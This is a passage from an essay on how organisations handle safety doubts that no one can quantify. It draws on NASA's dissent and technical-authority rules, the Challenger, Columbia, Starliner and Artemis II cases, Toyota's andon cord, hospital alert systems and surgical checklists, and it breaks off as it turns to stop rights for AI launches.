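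Requiring proof of safety can't be an absolute rule either. Rockwell said it could not guarantee safety, but that would have been true on any morning, and a programme that waits for a guarantee never flies. The objectors in both cases could still prove that conditions were outside the range anyone had tested, by 22 degrees for Challenger and by a factor of 400 for Columbia. Managers could reasonably have been required to justify going beyond that range, without any engineer having to estimate the risk. Such a rule would also have delayed some safe flights, since a vehicle that flies only a few times a year keeps encountering new conditions.

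### Normalisation of deviance

Both risks became acceptable through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which came out ten years after the Challenger accident. In this process, a group accepts a small departure from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or intending harm.

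The O-rings fit this description well. Their designers expected no erosion. When erosion appeared, Marshall worked out how much an O-ring could lose and still seal, and Mulloy agreed with the Rogers Commission that the limits for flying had risen with experience. At one point reviewers accepted a predicted worst case of 90 thousandths of an inch of erosion because a ring could still seal after losing 95. Later tests raised the 95 figure to 125.

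Foam loss had a similar history. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, yet the orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found seven flights that had lost foam from the same spot, including Columbia's last. After the sixth, in October 2002, managers for the first time declined to classify a known loss of this kind as an anomaly, which they would have had to resolve before the next launch. They asked for an explanation instead, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's planned return. During the flight, Ham called the reasoning for continuing to fly "lousy".

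One objection to Vaughan's account is that it lets individuals off too lightly. The Rogers Commission concluded that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, and that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Ham's e-mail is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because she saw that the reasoning was poor and was thinking mainly about the next launch. Some people also never came to see the deviation as normal. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began an October 1985 report with the word "HELP!" He thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals but, by his own account, did not tell the right people.

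Normalisation of deviance is also easier to identify after an accident than before one. Engineers learn by watching small departures from a design and finding that some are harmless, and from inside the organisation this looks the same as normalising a dangerous one. A better test is whether anyone can explain why the departure is harmless. NASA could not do that for foam, since it was still studying why the foam came off. Vaughan's account and the commission's can both be partly true, but they call for different remedies. An organisation needs rules about reporting if managers hide problems, and someone whose judgement does not depend on the schedule if everyone has gradually stopped seeing them.

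The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's management practices were as much to blame for the accident as the foam. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

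## NASA's formal dissent and technical authority

NASA departed somewhat from the Columbia board's recommendation. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes an early plan for "technical warrants", modelled on a US Navy submarine safety programme. Warrant holders would have worked outside the authority and budget of any project. NASA replaced this plan with an arrangement closer to the one at its Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, and applied it to all its projects, not only the shuttle. In 2007 it also added a uniform procedure to its project rules for anyone who thinks a decision is wrong.

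### Two lines of authority

Two separate lines of officials oversee every NASA mission. Managers, from the heads of the mission directorates at headquarters down to the managers of single projects, hold programmatic authority and have to deliver the mission on time and within its budget. Engineers, safety officials and doctors hold technical authority and do not answer for cost or schedule. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) calls this kind of separation the cornerstone of NASA's structure.

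Both lines of authority begin with the Administrator, who heads the agency. NASA's *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (2020) traces authority over engineering and safety from the Administrator through the associate administrator to the chief engineer and the chief of safety and mission assurance. These two chiefs delegate it to the directors of NASA's centres, who pass it to named individuals. Authority over health goes to the chief health and medical officer.

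NASA separates technical authority from project management through funding and appointments. According to its *Technical Authority FAQs*, a project's chief engineer holds a written delegation, and the post is funded from outside the project. Managers in the centre's engineering department sign the chief engineer's performance appraisal, so a chief engineer who opposes a launch need not worry about a bad review from the project manager. The project does pay its working engineers, so they cannot hold technical authority, however expert they are.

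Technical authority is not fully separate from the programmes and projects it oversees. Under the 2007 rules, a project's technical authority could also manage its systems engineering, in which case the project manager had a say in the appointment. NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007) barred people in both roles from making the final decision on changes to certain requirements unless an engineer without the conflict agreed. Centre directors have a less obvious conflict, since they hold technical authority while their centres depend on programmes for work.

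### When the two lines disagree

If a project and a technical authority disagree, the outcome depends on who set the disputed requirement. NASA's engineering, safety and medical offices issue some requirements for the whole agency, and a project sets others for itself as it designs its spacecraft.

NASA's training slides illustrate this with a pressure tank. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agency rules require a tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and the project chooses 1.8 because it does not fully trust a new material. The project can later go back to 1.5 on its own authority. If it wants 1.4, it needs a waiver of the agency's rule from the technical authority.

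The project manager must accept the technical authority's answer to such a request, withdraw the request or appeal to a higher level. The technical authority can only advise on the project's own requirements. He or she sits on the project's boards, argues the case there and may file a dissent if the chair decides otherwise, but the project's decision stands while the dissent is considered.

The burden of proof depends on whether a written requirement covers the danger. Columbia's foam loss violated a design requirement, and under these rules a manager would need a technical authority's agreement to keep flying with it. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for Challenger's O-rings, so an engineer with a similar worry today would have to persuade somebody. Most unquantified concerns are like the O-rings, because people don't write requirements for qualities they haven't learned to measure.

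Before giving a binding answer, a technical authority must consult colleagues and settle any differences among them, so that the project gets the view of the engineering community rather than one person's opinion. This protects managers from eccentric rulings, but it can filter out a minority's doubt before the project manager hears it. An engineer in that minority can still file a dissent.

### Filing a dissent

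A NASA team member who disagrees with a decision can either fully support it anyway or file a formal dissent. The rules include no option for recording a doubt without requesting action.

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, sets three conditions for a dissent. The disagreement must have a sound rationale and not be "unyielding opposition". It must be important enough for higher management to review, which only the dissenter decides. The dissenter must also specifically ask NASA to record the dissent and resolve it through the formal process.

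The slides also describe a dissent as "a big deal!" and list remarks that do not qualify as one, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" and "The other alternative is better."

Once someone files, the 2007 procedure runs as follows.

1. The dissenter tells the decision-maker that this is a formal dissent. Ideally, the team has already heard the argument while it was deliberating.
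2. The two sides write a joint memo. It defines the issue, lists the facts they agree on, and gives each side's position, reasons and recommendation.
3. The memo goes to the next level of management. The level above that also learns that a dissent exists.
4. The higher manager decides and documents the decision. The dissenter and the notified managers receive it, and it becomes part of the project's record.
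5. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal to the next level, and if necessary all the way to the Administrator.

NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* explain the reasons for writing a disagreement down and for telling the second level of management up. Other programmes had found that writing a disagreement down makes it less personal, and that the two sides often understand each other better and settle it before it goes any higher. Telling the second level up lets senior managers step in early and prepares them to decide quickly if the dispute reaches them. At Marshall in 1986, a manager decided on his own not to pass Thiokol's objection upward. The 2007 rules require managers to pass an objection upward once somebody files it.

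A dispute between the two lines of authority moves up both at the same time. If the manager of one part of a spacecraft disagrees with that part's chief engineer, the project manager and the project's chief engineer try to settle it, and the programme above them is told. If they fail, the dispute goes to the programme manager and the programme's chief engineer, then to the head of the mission directorate and NASA's chief engineer. Both lines end with the Administrator, who can always break a tie.

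The handbook requires an official who overrules a lower-level decision, or who rejects a dissent that the dissenter may still appeal, to explain the decision to the person who raised the issue and to the officials above. The 2007 slides required managers to document the decision and send it to the dissenter, but did not explicitly require them to explain a rejection.

Neither version sets a deadline, though both call for a "timely" resolution. In urgent cases, the 2007 rules let the two sides present their case orally and do the paperwork afterwards. The handbook also lets a centre director request an expedited hearing at any level, including the Administrator's.

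Formal dissent provides a record, a reasoned reply and escalation, but it does not stop the work. According to the 2007 slides, managers should resolve a dissent before acting whenever possible, but a project manager may proceed "at risk" while the dissent is still being escalated, even if the dissenter is a technical authority. The next level of both lines must hear about this beforehand. The handbook's steps neither repeat this permission nor withdraw it. A separate rule lets the chief of safety and mission assurance suspend any operation, but only in an extreme case of unacceptable risk.

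### What the test does to an unmeasured doubt

The three-part test doesn't require a number. Boisjoly could have met it on the night before Challenger's launch, because he could explain his fear and say what NASA should do. But he might not have used the dissent process. He worked for a contractor, and the handbook applies to contractors only as far as their contracts provide. Someone also has to request the process, and he said nothing when NASA asked whether anyone disagreed.

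The test is much harder to pass for someone who cannot explain their doubt. The handbook rules out "vague or unyielding opposition", whereas the 2007 slides ruled out only unyielding opposition. Hyde and colleagues call the process "data-driven" and expect a well-supported argument. An OpenAI tester who could say only that a model felt slightly off would probably fail this test. That is defensible, because a senior manager cannot weigh an objection that nobody can state, and the two sides cannot write a joint memo about it.

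Someone with an unquantified concern first needs help working out the reason for it. At Goddard, this is partly the job of the technical authorities. Before anyone files a dissent, they are supposed to look for people who may disagree with a decision, help them resolve the disagreement and explain their reasoning to the project manager. After a filing, they guide the dissenter through the appeals and make sure the relevant data arrive on time. This may be the most useful part of the system for unquantified concerns, although it depends on a senior engineer having the time and willingness to help.

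### How the rules changed

NASA said it introduced the 2007 rules because some dissenting views had not reached decision-makers at the right level, and it cited Challenger and Columbia as examples. The rules were meant to encourage people to speak up and to clarify what each side of a dispute had to do.

In February 2017 an internal team began to check whether NASA still met the intent of the Columbia board's report, and it later recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority. According to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), a council of senior managers kept the existing scope after reading comments from across the agency. The council also kept the separate funding, but told the chief financial officer to identify the minimum that needed separate funding and to highlight "potential overages". The team was working within a wider review of NASA's business services,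 so saving money probably mattered as well as safety. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) set a deadline of February 2019 for a plan to deal with a funding risk to the medical authority.

The same team also looked at dissent. At the time, NASA called an everyday disagreement a "dissenting opinion" and a formal one a "Dissenting Opinion", shortened to "do" and "DO" in its memos. The team recommended guidelines on when to turn a "do" into a "DO". The council chose instead to publicise the process for escalating dissent, shorten it where appropriate and teach staff that they had a responsibility to raise dissent. Senior leaders were to reaffirm their own responsibility for openness. The council evidently thought that people did not know the process or hesitated to use it, and that a more precise threshold would not help.

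NASA adopted the name "formal dissent" in August 2020, when it also updated the process. The handbook's list of changes does not explain the new name, but unlike the old one, it does not depend on capital letters. The December 2023 revision clarified parts of technical authority and added a section on technical excellence, which argues that the quality of oversight is limited by the skills of the people who do it. The handbook's printed expiry date was January 2025, so a later edition may differ.

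Some of the confusion remained after the name changed. In 2023, Hyde and colleagues noted that NASA still had no agency-wide definition of informal dissent.

### STS-121: the Administrator overrules his safety chief

The best-known case of a NASA Administrator overruling a recorded objection came in 2006, a year before the formal rules. It concerned Discovery's flight STS-121, the second shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia. On the first, in 2005, a large piece of foam had come off the fuel tank, though it missed the orbiter. NASA removed that section of foam but left dozens of smaller foam wedges, called ice/frost ramps, which stop ice from forming on the brackets that hold pipes to the outside of the tank. These ramps had also shed foam on earlier flights.

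At the flight readiness review in June, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, opposed the launch. They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. NASA had rated the hazard of foam from the ramps "probable" and "catastrophic", meaning that the foam could be expected to destroy a shuttle over the life of the programme.

Michael Griffin, the Administrator, heard them out and decided to fly. He did not think this put the crew's lives at risk, because the astronauts could inspect the heat shield in orbit and wait on the International Space Station for another shuttle if they found serious damage. NASA had also just made a large change to the tank, and a second would have made the flight's results harder to interpret. A delay would leave less time for the flights needed to complete the station before the shuttle's retirement in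 2010, and he regarded schedule pressure as a danger in itself. Griffin acknowledged that he was risking the orbiter, and said he would move to shut down the programme if NASA lost another one.

O'Connor and Scolese's objection went on record at the review, and they did not withdraw it. In a joint statement, they repeated that NASA should redesign the ramps before launching, but said they did not see a threat to the crew's safe return and that the agency was knowingly accepting the risk. Discovery launched on 4 July, with a rescue shuttle in preparation, and landed safely on 17 July. The tank shed some foam, which did no serious damage.

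The safe landing was very weak evidence of who was right. Suppose the chance of losing the orbiter was 1 in 100 on Griffin's view and 1 in 20 on the objectors' view (both figures are invented). A safe flight was then 99% likely on Griffin's view and 95% likely on the objectors', so someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would still give the objectors' figure a 49% chance after the landing. It would take 34 safe flights in a row to bring that down to 20%, and the shuttle flew only 20 more times before it retired.

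The three men disagreed less about the odds than about what was worth risking, a question no flight could have settled. O'Connor and Scolese accepted that the crew could probably get home, but not that the schedule justified risking the vehicle.

Griffin's decision comes close to a reasoned override, although he gave many of his reasons to the press. Everyone knew who had decided, why, and against whose advice. Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the following year, so the objection did not obviously harm his career. But he and O'Connor were among the most powerful technical officials in the agency, and the Administrator was in the room, so the case is weak evidence about what happens to a junior engineer who dissents.

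### Who files, and who keeps quiet

NASA does not appear to publish a count of formal dissents, so outsiders cannot tell how often people file them. The three examples in the Goddard seminar concerned a backup control mode on the XRISM X-ray telescope, a laser on the Earth-observing instrument ATLAS and a rating for equipment used near flammable gases. At least one centre therefore uses the process for ordinary engineering disputes as well as crewed launches.

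The seminar also hints at why the number may be low. Hyde and colleagues use "churn" to describe disagreements that drag on outside the process. By their account, this most often happens when people still strongly disagree after a project has accepted a risk, but nobody has filed a dissent. The term also covers threats to file that hold up decisions, and dissenters who continue the dispute after a manager has ruled.

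Managers have a legitimate complaint about churn, since a project cannot reopen every decision each week. The paper also says that good engineering is not churn and that NASA does not permit retribution for a formal dissent. Still, the label could be used against anyone persistent. An engineer who strongly suspects a problem but has no firm evidence may have a concern too vague to file, yet if he keeps raising it, colleagues can accuse him of churn. He needs time to investigate, which the process does not provide.

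### Starliner: nothing to dissent from

The most detailed evidence of pressure comes from the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes how five thrusters failed as Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the station in June 2024. The capsule could not move forward until the crew and ground controllers had recovered some of the thrusters. NASA spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. It brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

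Rumours of formal dissents circulated that August. According to another article in The Space Review, NASA officials replied that there was no consensus yet about what to do and therefore nothing to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, then chief of safety and mission assurance, recalled that most people felt they needed more data. The officials' answer fits the procedure as Goddard teaches it, which begins only once someone has made a decision. But a decision can take months, and until then people with doubts depend on how well the meetings work.

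These meetings worked badly. NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and published their report in February 2026. They concluded that strong personalities in the programme and at Boeing had discouraged dissent by presenting data so optimistically that some interviewees took it for lobbying. Some staff felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Challenger's engineers had faced the same reversal in 1986.

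Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes a person who told investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Others recalled yelling in meetings. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that colleagues berated safety engineers on muted microphones.

It was also unclear who had the authority to decide. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* lists overlapping roles among the programme that bought the flight, the space station programme and Boeing. To dissent formally, engineers need to know what has been decided and whom to appeal to next, and for much of the summer Starliner's engineers knew neither. The Space Review reports that the meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one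 in case the crew's return was decided there. Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's outside safety panel, argued that declaring a mishap early would have made the lines of authority much clearer.

NASA also knew too little about Boeing's spacecraft for technical authority to work well, which the investigators blamed on a "hands-off approach" at the start of the programme. Even an independent engineer with secure funding cannot object to a design flaw that he has no means of seeing. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports similar criticism from Jared Isaacman, NASA's current Administrator, who said that mistakes began at the programme's inception.

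The interviews are limited evidence because the speakers are anonymous, the published quotations do not show how many of the 66 felt silenced, and people may remember an angry dispute as worse than it was. The doubters may have felt ignored, but on the most important question NASA took the cautious course and left the two crew members on the station.

The findings suggest that formal protections did little to keep discussion open. The ban on retribution, the right of appeal and the separate funding all existed in 2024, but people still stopped talking. NASA's public statement on the report acknowledges leadership missteps and "cultural breakdowns" but does not mention formal dissent, which leaves unclear whether anyone filed one. Isaacman promised that leaders would be held accountable. According to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026),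 astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028 because the capsule needs further safety redesigns.

### Artemis II: an objection from outside

While NASA was preparing to release the Starliner report, it was also answering objections to Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon in more than fifty years. The Orion capsule had returned from an uncrewed test in 2022 with unexpected damage to its heat shield. NASA kept a nearly identical shield for the crewed flight and planned a different path through the atmosphere to reduce the strain on it.

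Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the team that independently reviewed the damage, told KQ2, "This is a deviant heat shield," and said that it was not the one NASA would want to give its astronauts. He still sided with those who thought the mission safe. Charles Camarda, another former astronaut and a NASA research scientist for two decades, disagreed. He told AccuWeather that he had spent months trying to get the agency's leaders to heed his warnings.

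On 8 January 2026 Isaacman invited both men to a meeting with NASA's heat shield experts. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, a first-person account attributed to Camarda, complains that the meeting opened with a declaration that the decision was final, and that he would not be allowed to present his position. *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, a Behind the Black blog post quoting a report in *Ars Technica*, confirms that Isaacman accepted the plan to fly at the outset, but describes his purpose more kindly, as easing the two men's concerns by letting them question the experts.

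Both accounts may be accurate. Camarda received an explanation, which is more than many objectors get, but only after the decision, though NASA's flight readiness review, the formal meeting that clears a rocket for launch, had not yet taken place. As an outsider, he had no standing in the formal dissent process, which would have required agency managers to write down with him which facts they agreed on and then put both positions before someone who had not yet decided. Public accounts do not make clear whether anyone inside NASA filed a formal dissent over the heat shield.

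Isaacman said in January that he had full confidence in the shield, and Artemis II launched on 1 April. Ed Pope, a heat shield specialist who opposed the plan, had told Scientific American that the mission would probably end successfully, since he did not believe the risk was above 50 per cent. He objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew, and that objection would still hold if the crew returned safely.

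## Stopping the line at Toyota and in the operating room

An engineer who files a formal dissent at NASA gets a record, a reply and a right of appeal, but managers may continue the work in the meantime. Some factories and hospitals give workers stop-the-line authority, the right to halt work at once when something looks wrong, without first having to prove the danger. Toyota is the best-known example, although a worker who raises the alarm there usually doesn't stop the line.

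### How the andon cord works

Cars on a Toyota assembly line move past a row of workstations, and each worker has about a minute to do one job on each car. Each worker can reach a cord, or in some plants a button, that sets off a signal called an andon, after a Japanese word for lantern. Lean Blog (2026), a website about Toyota's management methods, describes what happens when someone pulls the cord.

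1. An alarm sounds and a yellow light comes on. A signboard shows which workstation needs help.
2. The line keeps moving towards a fixed position, the point where one complete work cycle ends. This leaves perhaps 5 to 30 seconds.
3. A team leader comes to the workstation and helps the worker correct the problem.
4. If they correct it in time, the leader pulls the cord again, the light goes back to green and the line never stops.
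5. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position.

In a 1992 booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Toyota explained that delaying a line stop gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the workstations in step if the line does stop. According to Lean Blog (2024), only one section of the line then stops, because stocks between the sections let the others keep running.

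The cord combines escalation and pause, two powers on the ladder in the first section. It also reverses NASA's default, because the line stops unless someone deals with the problem by a set point.

This arrangement depends on the team leader being free. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) draws on the account of Harada, a Toyota veteran, who wrote that team leaders should be available to answer calls instead of busy making parts, and should use the time between calls to look into the causes of earlier ones. Toyota therefore pays its most experienced workers to keep some time free so that they can respond within seconds.

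Workers pull the cord very often, but published counts differ widely. The BBC reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it about 2,000 times a week. Gemba Academy, a training company, cited 5,000 times a day, a figure from the plant's own virtual tour. The second count is more than ten times the first, though the two may cover different parts of the plant or different kinds of call. At 2,000 vehicles a day, the higher figure works out to two or three pulls per vehicle. Many of these pulls are not about a fault in the car, since workers also use the cord when they run short of parts or need help.

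Toyota does not appear to publish how many cord pulls stop the line, but Lean Blog's account suggests that most do not. Each line in Kentucky produced a car about every 55 seconds. A one-minute stop therefore lost only about one car's worth of output, so a plant can tolerate many false alarms.

### Ford's quiet line

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer most responsible for Toyota's production methods, said a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, also had andon cords and pulled them twice a week, according to a BBC report quoted by Lean Blog (2007).

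Ford had done much more than install the cords. Jeffrey Liker, who has written several books on Toyota, told Lean Blog that Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened. Ford had also created team leaders who were trained in problem solving and available to respond to calls. The BBC blamed the silence on generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

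Mistrust is a more plausible explanation for the few pulls than a lack of problems, because a brand-new plant is unlikely to have had a thousandth as many problems as an established Toyota one. The evidence, though, is one journalist's comparison of two plants at one moment. In April 2026, Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) was still asking readers whether the number had improved. The case at least shows that a company can install the equipment and copy the job titles and still get almost no reports of problems from its workers.

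### Virginia Mason's patient safety alerts

Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, also copied Toyota, and by its own account with more success. Its executives toured Toyota's factories in Japan in 2002. Cathie Furman, the nurse who headed quality and compliance, saw a worker stop the line and people run over to help. She thought that a nurse who did the same would get yelled at. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter from a book about the hospital, reports that most employees believed they would be fired or otherwise punished if they reported their own mistakes. It also reports that some executives worried that errors were so common in medicine that the hospital would stop and never restart.

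The hospital launched its Patient Safety Alerts that autumn. Anyone who sees something that has harmed or could harm a patient must halt the activity and report it through a hotline or an online form. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) describes how the hospital responds. A patient safety specialist is on duty at all hours and grades each alert by how likely the problem is to recur and to cause harm. A red alert requires an immediate investigation, and a senior executive goes to where the problem arose. The hospital must resolve red alerts within 24 hours, orange alerts within 72 hours and yellow alerts within a week.

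Two rules have made it hard for managers to dismiss a call. In the early years, an executive could not decide alone that a call did not qualify as an alert. Furman had to agree, and if she was unsure, so did Gary Kaplan, the chief executive. Since January 2007, executives have also had to present every red alert to a committee of the hospital's board, and only the board can close the case. Furman noticed that executives tended to get anxious before these presentations.

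At first the hospital accepted only "significant" events, and staff and executives argued for so long about which events qualified that repairs were delayed. In February 2005, it began to accept every concern about a patient's safety or well-being and to sort them by colour afterwards. About 1% were red, 8% orange and the rest yellow, which can include concerns as minor as an out-of-date tuna sandwich. At NASA, by contrast, a person may file a formal dissent only about something important enough for higher management.

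The episode that convinced many employees began when a nurse who was about to give a patient chemotherapy noticed that the patient had not had two tests the protocol required, one of them a heart scan. The doctor told her to start anyway. She called the chief of cancer services, who agreed with her and told the doctor so. The doctor then phoned and berated her. She reported this too, and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated. Senior executives thanked her in person.

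She had a written protocol to support her, however, which most people with an unquantified concern do not. The case of Mary McClinton, aged 69, is a better test. In November 2004 she came in for a procedure to treat an aneurysm. Three clear liquids stood in steel bowls on the preparation table. A technician took antiseptic from the wrong bowl to fill a syringe labelled as contrast dye, a doctor injected it, and she died 19 days later. According to Bob Caplan, a doctor at the hospital, some people who had been in the room before that day had looked at the table and wondered whether it was safe. None of them had used the alert system, which was two years old by then.

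The hospital responded by putting the antiseptic on swab sticks so that nobody could draw it into a syringe. It also replaced its planned list of annual goals with a single goal, safety. Sarah Patterson, another executive, collected staff members' reasons for staying silent. Some had reported problems before and seen nothing happen, some thought colleagues would shun them, and others said reporting took too much time. Furman believes the number of alerts rose sharply when employees saw the hospital fix things that had bothered them for years.

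By September 2014 staff had raised 50,000 alerts, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. By the end of that year the average had reached 879 a month, or roughly two a year for each of the 5,000 employees. In a 2013 survey, 80% of respondents said that staff speak up freely when they see something that may harm a patient. Professional liability claims against the hospital fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015.

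These are the hospital's own figures, from an institute that teaches its methods to others, and they are not compared with figures from a similar hospital that had no alerts. Virginia Mason also began to apologise quickly after errors and to pay for the extra care, which could have reduced claims without any change in safety. The figures count alerts, just as Toyota's count cord pulls, and do not show how often anyone halted a treatment. They are much better evidence that employees came to use the system than that it made patients safer.

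### The pause before the incision

Operating rooms also have a pause that nobody has to call for. The World Health Organization's 2008 surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, just before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The whole team stops for the second check, called the time-out.

Everyone gives their name and role. They confirm who the patient is, which operation is planned and where on the body. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthesia staff then raise any concerns about this patient, and the nurses report on sterility and equipment. Finally, the team checks that the patient has had any antibiotics they need within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

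The pause happens whether or not anyone has a doubt, so a person who has one doesn't need to stop the work. Each profession also has its own turn to speak. A small group asked about its own subject is probably less likely to stay silent than a whole conference call asked a general question, as NASA did before Challenger's launch.

Hospitals teach staff set phrases for interrupting outside these planned pauses. One common script, known by its initials as CUS, moves from "I am concerned" to "I am uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue". Under the two-challenge rule, a person who gets no adequate answer to a challenge repeats it. If that also fails, they take stronger action, such as calling a more senior colleague. Because the rule requires a second challenge, a junior nurse doesn't have to judge whether it would be rude to persist.

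### Two studies with different answers

The checklist became famous through the evidence in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). They recorded what happened to 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, then introduced the checklist and followed another 3,955. The rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

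Five years later, a much larger study found almost no effect. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

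The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Urbach and colleagues ruled out anything like the halving of deaths in the first study, but not a modest benefit. Their estimate is consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the small drop they saw was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

The hospitals in the two studies also differed before they adopted the checklist. About 10% of the patients in the first study had surgery without an overnight stay, compared with 61% in Ontario, where operations were already safer. At one of Haynes's hospitals, only 30% of patients had been getting antibiotics at the right time. That rose to 96% with the checklist, and complications there fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Without that hospital, complications still fell from about 10.0% to 7.0% in the published figures. But a list that reminds staff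 to give antibiotics will help most where they have been forgetting. Deaths fell less at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, and the drop was not statistically significant. Yet Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, note that acceptance of the checklist is still limited in developing countries, where the first study found the larger gains.

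How hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. Haynes and colleagues required a local leader and the administration's support at each hospital, visited every site and trained the staff. Ontario required hospitals to report their use of the checklist but did not require formal team training. Its hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that the patient safety expert Lucian Leape doubted this figure. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory but fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a complete checklist. Urbach and colleagues caution that much of this difference probably reflects which patients got a complete checklist, since a team rushing to save a dying patient may well skip the form.

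The first study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but the staff knew about the study either way. The study by Urbach and colleagues may have missed some complications because it relied on administrative records.

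Neither study measured whether anyone spoke up. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as counting sponges, and found that staff completed all six for 57% of patients, up from 34% before the checklist. They could not measure how well teams held the briefings. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the first study, large benefits appeared only where hospitals combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader checklist. The checklist may therefore help mainly by reminding people of known steps or by getting the team to talk, and only the second effect would help with a doubt that no step on the list covers.

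Ontario's experience is a warning for launch reviews. A company could add a checkbox to its launch form for whether reviewers' concerns have been considered, and managers could tick it every time without anyone listening to those concerns.

### What juniors do when a senior is wrong

Researchers have run more direct tests of speaking up by having senior doctors make mistakes on purpose. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, a study of simulated births, the consultant obstetrician followed a script with five errors of judgement or lapses in conduct, without the rest of the team knowing. Over 13 sessions with 39 people in all, the more junior staff mostly challenged the consultant indirectly rather than in the plain words that speaking-up courses teach.

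The trainees in *Facing hierarchy* behaved similarly. Eight residents, doctors in their third or fourth year of specialist training, faced a supervisor whose decision endangered a mother and her baby. Some only reported clinical facts the supervisor already had, while others chose and arranged the facts to change the supervisor's mind.

These studies are small and describe how people talk, so they cannot show how often a hint would have prevented harm on a real ward. An indirect remark may also be a sensible choice. Oncology staff interviewed for *Trade-offs between voice and silence* found it exceptionally hard to point out an error in front of the patient or colleagues. They often used questions or gestures, which did not always work.

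Training can help people speak up. In an experiment reported in the same paper, trainee anaesthetists challenged other doctors more often and more effectively in simulated operations after learning the two-challenge rule. It is less clear whether such gains last on the wards. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a 2026 analysis of hospital communication, lists reviews of many kinds of training, reporting systems and leadership programmes, and concludes that getting people to speak up remains difficult.

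Most staff already think they should speak up. In *The role of communication in the operating theatre*, a survey of trainee anaesthetists, about 91% rejected the idea that junior staff should not question senior decisions. But about 84% disagreed that their hospital held regular debriefings, so many of them may never learn whether their doubts were justified. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* lists fear of retribution and the expectation that nothing will change as reasons nurses stay silent. Virginia Mason's employees had given Patterson much the same reasons.

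The simulations suggest that a mild remark in a launch review may also hide a serious worry. A tester who says "It feels slightly off" may mean only that, or may be politely understating a much stronger concern. Rockwell's warning about the ice before Challenger's launch lost its force in this way. A manager can find out how serious the concern is by asking whether the person would stop the launch if the decision were theirs.

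### Would a stop right work for a chatbot launch?

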